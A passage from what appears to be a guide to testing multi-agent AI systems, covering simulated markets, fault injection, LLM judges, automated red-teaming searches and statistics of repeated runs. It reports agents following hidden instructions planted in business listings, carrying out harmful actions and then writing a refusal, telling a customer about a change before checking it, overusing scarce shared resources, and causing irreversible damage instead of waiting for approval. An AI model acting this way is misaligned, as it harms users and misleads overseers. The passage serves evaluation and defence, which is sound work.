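An agent's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what caused its action. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect the underlying computation. An agent's final message can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. Someone who read only the final message would count a refusal and miss the damage visible in the database.

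Reid and colleagues also suggest questioning agents mid-task about their knowledge and goals. The question becomes part of the agent's context and may change what it does next. Testers can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent restored from a saved state.

### A worked build: Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, built *Magentic Marketplace*, a software market in which agents buy and sell for simulated customers and businesses. The results date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

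Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The market's software lets an agent register, look up the available actions, and carry out an action. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying, and fetching new messages. Because agents look up the actions during the run, researchers can add one, such as refunds, without rebuilding the agents. Only assistant agents can search, and only service agents can make proposals, so businesses can't approach customers who haven't contacted them first, and unsolicited selling can't appear in the results.

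The researchers generated all the data, which covers restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. For each customer, the researchers created several businesses that sell the right items, but only some of those businesses offer the right extras. No customer's order is contained in another's, so an offer made for one customer can't satisfy another by accident. This makes scoring unambiguous but is less realistic, because real customers often want the same things.

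The score is the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a satisfied request, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average, V is $22. Buying the dish for $10 then gives a utility of $12 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and −$10 if it doesn't. The formula gives no value to a meal without outdoor seating, although most diners would still value it. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of the utilities of all completed purchases.

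Bansal and colleagues used markets of 33 customers with 99 businesses and 100 customers with 300 businesses, and ran every experiment five times. They compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest business that has the right items, and with the best possible total. When the assistant agents had to write their own searches, the commercial models beat the cheapest-business rule but not a rule that picked at random among businesses with the right items and extras. When the software gave each assistant agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Much of the loss therefore came from finding businesses.

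Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare in the large restaurant market by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary for general readers, reports that Sonnet 4 frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design partly causes the effect, since more conversations with unsuitable businesses make it more likely that a poor offer arrives first.

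The first proposal to arrive had a large advantage. Assistant agents accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, and Bansal and colleagues put its advantage over later proposals at 10 to 30 times. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain because the test seems to have been small. The shares Microsoft lists (such as 93.3%, 86.7%, 13.3% and 6.7%) are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. If so, the thirteenfold advantage with Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from 13 choices against one, and changing one choice could halve it.

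The result also depends on when the simulation delivers proposals. If the market collected all proposals and delivered them together, no business could gain by answering quickly. If the competing offers were equally good, as they were in a related test of list position, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The test would then show a habit that could hurt customers in a market where better offers arrive later.

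Bansal and colleagues also planted fake awards and reviews, and hidden instructions, in business descriptions. When the assistant agents ran on GPT-4o or on two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected. The market was static and agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so a business could cheat a customer without losing future trade. The experiments therefore can't show whether reputation would have limited the damage.

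### Defining and scoring a failure

Testers should write down what counts as a failure before the first run. If a buyer agent is ordering chairs, a failure might be two paid invoices for one purchase request when the run ends. Testers also have to decide in advance whether the run still counts as a failure if the agent cancels the second order an hour later. If they settle such cases after reading the transcripts, they can raise or lower the failure rate without noticing.

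*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) defines failure in a way that needs no interpretation. An agent fails if it accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than walking away. Huang and colleagues reduced the Magentic market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4, while the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. A seller that accepts $30 for all ten beans has given up $40 of value, so it has failed regardless of what it wrote during the negotiation. GPT-5 agents made no such deals in 1,000 rounds without special tactics, which gave Huang and colleagues a baseline for the manipulative tactics they tried afterwards.

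A short program can check both definitions by reading the logged state. It gives the same answer every time, and an agent can't change that answer by arguing. The program must check the right things, including what should not have changed. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the final state matched the expected one, with partial credit. About half of the tasks that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 failed a stricter assessment by a language model, mostly because of wrong details, ignored instructions or unwanted side effects. For example, an order for 100 chairs with the wrong address would match the expected state in almost every field.

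Some failures, such as one agent misleading another, leave no clear trace in the state. To detect them, testers need human readers or an *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies what agents did in a run. Ma and colleagues had their judge read the tool results and the database along with the conversation, and told it not to trust an agent's claims of success.

Testers should check a judge against cases where they know the answer, such as clean runs and runs with a planted fault. Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 transcripts and took the majority view, which gave 56 failures. Their chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted 66 failures in the same transcripts, and three other models counted 49, 54 and 72. The choice of judge alone could therefore change the measured failure rate by 23 percentage points.

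The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 of the 56 failures but also marked 12 of the 44 successes as failures. That suits a benchmark whose designers don't want to overstate success. It would be a serious problem for measuring a rare failure. If s is the share of real failures that a judge catches and f is the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then a true failure rate p appears as

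m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For this judge, s is about 0.96 and f about 0.27. If it made errors at the same rates on the chair purchase, a true failure rate of 12% would appear as about 36%, and the 1% rate after the company numbers its orders would appear as about 28%. The repair removes over 90% of the failures but would seem to remove less than a quarter. Testers who know s and f can solve the formula for p, but they have to measure both values on the system they are testing. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge again whenever the task, the network of agents, the models or the judge changes.

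A judge can also give different verdicts on the same transcript. Testers can measure this by having the judge score a saved set of transcripts repeatedly. Ma and colleagues had saved transcripts from each of two agents scored three times, and separately repeated the agents' full runs three times. They tested single agents, but the method works for groups too.

| Agent's model | Standard deviation when only the judging was repeated | Standard deviation when the full runs were repeated |
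|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of variation are small, and they are small enough for ranking models that differ by ten points. But the right-hand column includes the judge's noise, because the full runs also had to be judged. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the judge accounts for about 60% of the variance for GPT-5.4 (0.95² out of 1.21²). For Kimi 2.6, the judge alone seems to vary more than the judge and the agent together, which can't be true of the real values. Three repeats are too few to separate the two sources reliably.

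These figures are also averages over more than 250 tasks, so individual verdicts can flip without the average showing it, as happens with total scores for agents. A judge that decided about two dozen tasks at random, with even odds, and was perfectly consistent on the rest would produce a standard deviation of 0.95 points. A run of a simulated market yields only one transcript, and the verdict on it could be one of the random ones. Testers should therefore report how many individual verdicts change on rescoring and have people read those transcripts.

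## Provoking failures and searching for them

Once the chair company's testers have a simulation, logs and a definition of failure, they could run ordinary purchases and count the failures. This works for the double purchase, which happens in 12% of runs, but badly for rare failures. Suppose the bank's payment tool reports success without moving any money once in 1,000 purchases. The testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and they would learn little from one occurrence about how the agents usually respond.

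*Fault injection* means deliberately adding a malicious agent, false message, broken tool or shortage to a run. Here, the testers can make the payment tool report a false success every time. If the supplier goes unpaid in 40 of 50 such runs, the agents mishandle the fault about 80% of the time. To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, the testers also need to know how often the fault occurs:

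P(failure from this fault) = P(fault) × P(failure | fault) = 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

That is one purchase in 1,250. The 0.8 comes from the simulation, but the 0.001 has to come from another source, such as the bank's records.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts testers can save by provoking a failure. In an illustrative example, a risky system causes harm on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. About 4,400 prompts without any harm would cut the odds that the system is risky to a ninth of their earlier value. A single clean result would do the same if the test provokes harm in 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The saving depends on the gap between those two percentages. If a fault breaks both kinds of system equally often, the result doesn't help testers tell them apart. Deleting every message,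 for example, would stop any group of agents from buying chairs.

### Injecting a fault and keeping a control

Testers usually inject faults with software that sits between the agents, or between an agent and its tools. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay, drop or shorten a message without changes to the main workflow, and it marks the fault in the log.

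Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used this approach on small groups of agents doing 100 web, coding and office tasks. They dropped, delayed or altered requests for work, tool results and evidence passed to the agent making the final decision. They ran each combination of task, model, arrangement of agents and fault three times, with clean runs for comparison. In the clean runs, messages passed unchanged through the same interception software, so the software itself could not explain a difference.

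Zhou and colleagues also checked that each fault had taken effect. Of 16,200 planned faults, 318 never did, for instance because the run ended before the message was sent. They left out these runs, which couldn't show whether the group would survive the fault.

About 80% of the runs with a fault ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, 21% were silent: the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, and zero when the final evidence was lost. A missing message tends to stop the work, while a shortened one still looks valid. *AgentCheck* (2026), which changes one tool response and holds the others constant, also found that silently wrong data was a bigger weakness than crashes in five agent configurations.

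The 76% figure depends partly on the scoring. Some tasks required agents to support their answers with evidence. In one example, the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing.

Chance still affects the result when a faulty run is paired with a clean one. Zhou and colleagues measure damage as the share of faulty runs that fail when the matching clean run succeeded. If a task succeeds in 80% of clean runs and a fault has no effect, the faulty run will still fail in 20% of the pairs in which the clean run succeeded, so the fault will appear to do 20% damage. Testers can measure this false damage by pairing clean runs with other clean runs. It matters most when the fault is mild or the agents often fail the task anyway. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes enough clean runs to estimate it, with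 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks.

### Five kinds of fault

Reid and colleagues list many ways to disturb a group of agents. Most fall under the five kinds below, and each kind needs its own control.

| Fault | In the chairs example | Weakness it tests | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or malfunctioning agent | The seller agent invoices for chairs nobody ordered | Trusting other agents too easily | The same group with an honest, working seller agent |
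| False information | A message gives the wrong bank account for the supplier | Acting on claims, or passing them on, without checking | The same message with the right account |
| Broken tool | The payment tool reports a payment it didn't make | Relying on a tool's report without checking the result | The same run with a working tool |
| Scarcity | Two buyer agents each need 100 chairs, but only 120 are left | Hoarding, deceiving or breaking rules under pressure | The same run with 250 chairs |
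| Conflicting goals | Each department's buyer agent is told to protect only its own budget | Choices that suit each agent but harm the group | The same agents with a shared goal |

**Malicious or malfunctioning agents.** *TodyComm* (2026) reports tests in which six agents answered general-knowledge questions together, with some instructed to argue for wrong answers in the style of an expert. Accuracy was 77% with no such agents, 69% with two, 57% with three and 46% with four. Each malicious agent replaced an honest one, so part of the drop may come from losing the honest agent's help. A second control, in which the replaced agents stay silent, would separate the two effects. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. Testers should try both, because a check that catches careless errors may miss a persuasive lie.

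**False information.** Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim and followed it through groups of agents. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. They fitted a model of the spread to four communication arrangements. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents had adopted the claim, and agents rarely dropped it once they had accepted it (the fitted rate was at most 2.5% per round).

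**Broken tools.** *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a test of single agents whose tools failed permanently, briefly or on and off. Their average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its normal score as one with 20 billion. Permanent faults were the most common, so scores might fall less when a service has mostly brief outages.

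A broken tool can also expose different weaknesses in different runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline's booking tool report success while leaving the reservation unchanged. Agents could discover this by reading the reservation, but some did so only after telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Across all the faults it tested, there were 44 runs in which an agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Only the 17 can support a claim that agents ignored the evidence. In the other 27, agents seem to have checked too late, which calls for a different repair.

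**Scarcity.** In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refilled each round. They varied the refill rate and kept demand the same. Groups built on GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when its peak refill covered their demand. When demand was 20% above the peak, the average reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. Because only the refill rate changed, the comparison supports the claim that scarcity caused the overuse.

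Without a run with abundant resources, testers can easily blame scarcity for behaviour that would have happened anyway. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports up to 36 transgressions in one simulation even when resources were plentiful. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents were more aggressive under abundance than in the other conditions.

Having the testers impose the shortage themselves also matters. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents low on stock had 58% higher odds of sending a message that a judge classed as misaligned. Nobody had assigned the low stock, so those agents may have differed from the others in other ways too. With two other judges, the odds were 36% and 31% higher, and both results were consistent with no link.

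**Conflicting goals.** Each agent in *Draining the Energy Commons* was told to protect its own electricity supply, which could conflict with the group's interest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that, under the same rules, even purely selfish ideal agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The conflict alone therefore doesn't explain the overuse, and the agents seem to have given later rounds too little weight. A run in which the agents share one goal would test this.

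### Searching for scenarios automatically

Testers can only inject the faults they think of. Automated scenario search uses a language model, the attacker, to propose more of them in a loop:

1. **Generate.** The attacker writes a scenario, including the task, the starting state and any planted fault.
2. **Run.** The agents carry out the task in the simulation.
3. **Score.** A program or an LLM judge decides whether a failure occurred.
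4. **Revise.** The attacker receives the results and writes new scenarios, often variations on those that caused failures.

For the chairs, the attacker might begin with a late delivery, which the agents handle well. It might then try a late delivery with a partial refund and find that the payment agent pays the full invoice again. It would then vary the refund in later scenarios.

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) applies this loop to a simulated society of 100 agents that work in areas such as finance, health and science. In each round, the software picks one or more agents at random and the attacker writes a scenario for them. Another model decides which agent acts next and gives the agents beliefs or emotions. Several judges then score each agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (very helpful), and the worst score counts. A further model summarises each agent's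 weaknesses for the attacker. Each experiment lasted 100 rounds.

The paper compares an attacker that doesn't see past scenarios with two that do. One gets a single list of past scenarios and their scores. The other gets separate lists of successes and failures and is told to write more scenarios like the successes. Separate lists produced a larger share of harmful scenarios than no history in seven of eight pairings of attacker and target, and the single list did so in five. Some differences were large. With DeepSeek R1 as the attacker and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target, the share of harmful scenarios was 47% without history, 27% with the single list and 66% with separate lists. Other differences were only a few percentage points, which chance can easily produce in 100 rounds.

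Scenarios with several agents always exposed more failures than scenarios with one, which the paper presents as a sign that interaction may make agents less safe. But a scenario counts as harmful if at least one agent misbehaves, so adding agents would raise the rate even if interaction had no effect. If each agent independently misbehaves 20% of the time, a scenario with three agents will be harmful 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A fair control would give the same agents the same tasks separately and count how often at least one misbehaves.

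### X-AgentRed

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger search. It tests one personal agent at a time, rather than a group, in a simulated ecosystem of 30 services with 914 tools, including email, payments and smart-home controls. The user's request is always harmless, and the search looks for cases where fulfilling it causes harm.

The attacker first lists what each tool needs, what it does and what harm it could cause. It then links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs, which produces a map with 29,367 links. For example, a tool that creates a document is linked to one that shares it. To build a scenario, the software starts from a tool that could cause harm and works backwards along the links. The attacker then writes a request and a starting state to fit. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to sort out a disputed subscription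 charge and send a summary to the billing team. The agent posted the customer's address, payments and internal case notes in the team's channel, which an outside debt-collection company could read.

The search produced 250 scenarios for each of four target models in five cycles of 50. After each cycle, it swapped some tools in successful scenarios and tried to repair scenarios in which the agent got stuck. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judges agreed.

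| Target model | Harmful scenarios out of 250 | Share | Share if either judge is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The average was 19.2%, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier search methods. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate of how often a scenario from this search leads to harm on a single try, not of how often any particular scenario does. The 49 harmful runs out of 250 could come from 49 scenarios that always cause harm and 201 that never do, or from 250 scenarios that each cause harm about one time in five. An engineer could reproduce and study all 49 failures in the first case, but most of them wouldn't recur on another try in the second.

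The design also can't show how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated. Later scenarios build on earlier successes, so a lucky find in the first cycle can steer the rest. For this reason, Jung and colleagues describe the five cycles as one adaptive run, not as independent trials. For GLM-5.2, the share of harmful scenarios in the five cycles was 20%, 44%, 30%, 36% and 28%. The average over all four models was 16.5% in the first cycle, 24% in the second and 20.5% in the last, so the search didn't steadily improve.

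Comparisons between models need similar care, because the search generated different scenarios for each model. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 is wide enough that its direction would probably hold, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only four scenarios, so its direction might not.

Some evidence suggests that the successes were not all luck. Variations on successful scenarios caused harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for randomly built ones. If every scenario had the same chance of causing harm, varying the successful ones wouldn't help. However, these figures pool the four models. A more vulnerable model produces more successes to vary, which would raise the 27.7% even if varying them had no benefit. Separate figures for each model would show whether varying them helps.

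A search can also accumulate a judge's mistakes, because it keeps and copies whatever the judge flags. Chouldechova and colleagues note that when an attack garbles a model's answers, the judge can wrongly flag them, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. Jung and colleagues read all 192 harmful runs and found no sign that the search was exploiting the judges' mistakes.

### How instructions change what a search finds

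Whoever sets up a search has to tell the attacker what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

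Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium ones. The effect of detail depended on the harm. With GLM-5.2 as the target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a specific harm such as producing the poison ricin.

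The type of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the choice of target model (1.31). The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for type and detail, because they come from comparing the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues attacked single models, so the exact figures may not apply to groups of agents.

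If the chair testers ask only for ways to lose money, their search may never report that the buyer agent gives employees' home addresses to the supplier. A finding of no privacy failures would then depend on the instructions as much as on the agents. Testers should publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe the instructions' length, target, examples and definitions.

### Why failures found by a search need fresh runs

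Suppose a search produces 250 scenarios for the chair agents, and each scenario fails 5% of the time. If the testers run each one once, about 12 will fail, and the testers might report 12 weaknesses. But these 12 are no more likely to fail than the other 238, so if the testers rerun them, they will probably see one failure or none.

The testers picked these scenarios because they had failed, so those initial failures can't be used to estimate how often the scenarios fail. If a scenario that fails 5% of the time fails in the search and passes one rerun, counting both runs gives a failure rate of 50%. Selecting scenarios this way can also make a useless repair look effective, because almost all of the 12 failed scenarios will pass on a rerun even without a repair.

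A different set of scenarios can produce the same first result. Suppose ten of the 250 fail 60% of the time and the other 240 fail 2.5% of the time. The search will again find about 12 failures, six from each group. Rerunning each failed scenario 20 times would separate the two groups, since a scenario from the first would fail about 12 times and one from the second once or not at all. The search would also have missed about four of the ten serious scenarios because they happened to pass on their only run, so rerunning some of the scenarios that passed is worthwhile too.

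To correct for this, testers search for failures in one set of runs and confirm them in another. Before the second set, they settle on the scenario, configuration, definition of failure and number of reruns. They start each rerun from a fresh copy of the environment, add control runs without the fault, and leave the original failure out of the count. They then report every scenario they reran, including those that never failed again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar check, a "reproducibility rate" that measures whether a failure can be triggered again in independent trials.

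When the attacker adapts during a run, the testers also have to decide whether a rerun should replay the same messages or generate new ones. X-AgentRed writes follow-up messages in response to the agent until harm occurs or it reaches a limit. Replaying those messages would show how often they lead to harm. Letting the software write new ones would show how often a persistent user with the same request causes harm, and that rate could be much higher.

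Confirming failures can take more runs than finding them. Rerunning each of X-AgentRed's 192 harmful scenarios 20 times would take 3,840 runs, compared with 1,000 scenarios in the original search. Rerunning only a random sample of the 192 would take fewer runs and show what share of them tend to recur. However, any scenario cited as a serious weakness or used to test a repair still needs its own fresh runs.

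## Deciding how many runs are enough

The number of fresh runs a scenario needs depends on what the testers want to claim about it. A few runs can show that a failure recurs. Measuring a 12% failure rate to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of runs, and so does ruling out a rate of 1%. Testers can calculate how many runs they need before they start.

### From a count to a range of rates

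The same count of failures can come from many different failure rates. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, works like this at the usual 95% level:

1. For the upper end, find the failure rate at which a count this low, or lower, would occur only 2.5% of the time.
2. For the lower end, find the rate at which a count this high, or higher, would occur only 2.5% of the time.

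Suppose the chair company's testers run one purchase and it fails. If the failure rate is p, a single run fails with probability p, so setting p = 0.025 gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.5%. The upper end is 100%, because a failure rate of 100% also fits the result. If the single run is clean, which happens with probability 1 − p, the interval goes from 0% to 97.5%. For ten clean runs in a row, the testers solve (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 and get an upper end of about 31%.

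| Result | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 failures in 1 run | 0% to 97.5% |
| 0 failures in 10 runs | 0% to 31% |
| 5 failures in 5 runs | 48% to 100% |
| 12 failures in 100 runs | 6% to 20% |
| 48 failures in 400 runs | 9% to 16% |

The last two rows have the same share of failures. Four times as many runs make the interval only about half as wide, so greater precision quickly requires many more runs.

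If none of n runs fails, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, a quick estimate known as the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After 100 runs without a failure, the limit is 3%. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, so its limit is a little lower than the upper end of the exact two-sided interval, which is about 3.7/n when n is large. The rule works poorly for small n. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives the example of zero failures in five runs, where the exact one-sided limit is 45% and the rule gives 60%.

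### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If a failure occurs at rate p, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

At a rate of 12%, the double purchase needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The table can also be read in reverse. After 59 runs without a failure, the testers can rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. For rarer failures, Reid and colleagues recommend stress tests rather than large numbers of ordinary runs.

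Khurdi tested single agents in simulated customer-service and IT systems, with 2,128 runs across nine models. A program compared the database before and after each run and looked for damage, meaning irreversible changes outside what the task allowed. In one task, which required the agent to stop and wait for a committee's approval, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (16%). At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the exact confidence interval for the rate is 5% to 33%, and at the lower end the auditor would need about 55 runs.

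In Khurdi's main set of 13 model-task combinations that had produced damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. That figure may not apply to everyday work, because Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage often but not always.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for single agents, reports the share of scenarios that fail at least once in k runs. This share rose with each added run for every model, so two systems can be compared only at the same k, as with repeated attacks.

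### Comparing two configurations

Running two configurations once each can never show that their failure rates differ. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, takes the total number of failures as given and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance would split them at least as unevenly as observed. If configuration A fails its run and configuration B doesn't, the only other possible split is the reverse, which is just as uneven, so the p-value is 1.

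Suppose every run of A fails and every run of B is clean. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs fail, and two of them are this uneven, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, p is 2/70, or 0.029. You therefore need at least four runs each to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and four are enough only if all the runs of one system fail and none of the other's do.

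Real differences are usually smaller. The chair company's 12 double purchases in 100 runs, against one in 100 with order numbers, give a p-value of about 0.003. With ten runs each, the testers would probably have learned nothing, since the old configuration produces ten clean runs in a row 28% of the time. A common planning formula gives the runs needed per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level:

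n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The required n is about 75 for a drop from 12% to 1% and about 350 for a drop from 12% to 6%. Fisher's test needs somewhat more.

A single comparison can mislead, as Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) show in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* They compared ways of passing on warnings about failed attempts, using 100 customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task there were no warnings to pass on, so the methods should have scored about the same. But one method beat another by 18 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. When they repeated the whole test, the same method lost by 3 points.

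Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also looked at ten published gains from multi-agent coordination. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the difference between two methods that were equivalent at this stage. They acknowledge that these gains may still be real, because the studies used other models and tasks. Their own tests each involved one assistant and a simulated customer, so the tests don't show how much results vary with larger groups of agents.

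Testers need fewer runs if they give both configurations the same tasks and compare the results task by task. According to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, detecting an increase in success rate from 50% to 60% takes 388 tasks per method when each method gets different tasks, and 249 when both get the same ones. Some tasks are harder than others, and comparing task by task removes the effect of those differences. It doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if every run uses the same purchase request. Testers should also alternate between the two configurations, so that an unannounced change at the model provider affects both equally.

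Comparisons of benchmark scores often need fewer repeats than comparisons of simulated markets, because each score already averages many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in their coding tests, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 repeats of the 500-task benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar calculations for methods that automatically improve agents. The median gain reported in nine papers was 3.4 points, and detecting that takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark. For a 1.2-point gain, the range is 33 to 181.

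### Why fifty agents are not fifty observations

A run of a simulated town can produce thousands of messages from dozens of agents, but those messages are no more independent than the ones from the six agents on Microsoft's platform that all passed on the same message. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. If each run has m agents, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of agents in the same run, then

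design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The number of agents divided by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 5.5, so they count as about 1.8 independent observations. Adding runs helps far more than adding agents to a run. With the same correlation, a thousand agents in one run count as about 2 independent observations, while twenty runs of ten agents count as about 36.

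Testers can't estimate r from a single run, because r depends on how much runs differ from one another. A significance test that treats the agents in one run as independent observations assumes r is zero. The simplest solution is to calculate one result per run, such as whether a double purchase occurred or what share of agents accepted a false rumour, and compare the runs.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, did this in a simulated society of 50 agents, which they ran ten times. They asked whether two agents were more likely to form a lasting pair if their first exchange was emotionally similar and unusually intense. Each run contained many pairs and many hours of contact, but they calculated one rate per run and tested the ten rates. Pairs with this kind of first exchange formed lasting ties at about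 1.24 times the usual rate.

Test cases can also depend on one another when they come from the same source. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark, derives 328 cases from 76 tasks and notes that cases from the same task are not independent. Its confidence intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks, but not how much the results would change if the same cases were run again.

Repeated answers to the same question are correlated too. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked single agents 50 research questions 64 times each, for 3,200 answers per model. The correlation between answers to the same question was between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model. At 0.5, the 3,200 answers give about as much information as 98 independent ones for estimating how well the agent would do on new questions.

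With a fixed budget, testers therefore do better to ask more questions and repeat each one less. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, results vary much more between questions than between repeats of the same question. Asking 100 questions four times each then gives a standard error 68% smaller than asking ten questions 40 times each. The chair testers should follow this advice if their claim covers purchases in general, but if it covers one particular scenario, they have to repeat that scenario.

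### What repeated runs have found

Few studies so far have published repeated runs of multi-agent systems. Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, describe a system of agents that tests touchscreen software in cars. One agent chooses the next action, another finds the right button, a third checks that choice, and a fourth judges the result. A test ends with a verdict that the feature works or has a bug, or with an error if the agents can't finish. Azevedo and colleagues ran six scenarios five times each.

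| Scenario | Average model calls per run | Correct verdicts in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Status bar | 18 | 5 |
| Bluetooth switch | 26 | 5 |
| System settings | 41 | 4 |
| Search for the seats app | 42 | 4 |
| Language selection (known bug) | 67 | 5 |
| Wi-Fi access point switch | 80 | 1 |

They conclude that longer, more complex scenarios are less stable. This is plausible, since every extra step is another chance for something to go wrong, but the evidence comes mostly from the Wi-Fi scenario. The language selection scenario took the second-highest number of calls, yet its verdict was the same in every run.

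Azevedo and colleagues also call fault detection perfectly consistent because the agents found the known bug in all five runs, but the true detection rate could still be as low as 48%. They also write that runs of the same scenario agreed whenever the agents reached a verdict. That was not true of the Wi-Fi scenario, where one run ended with the verdict that the switch works, two with a bug report and two with an error.

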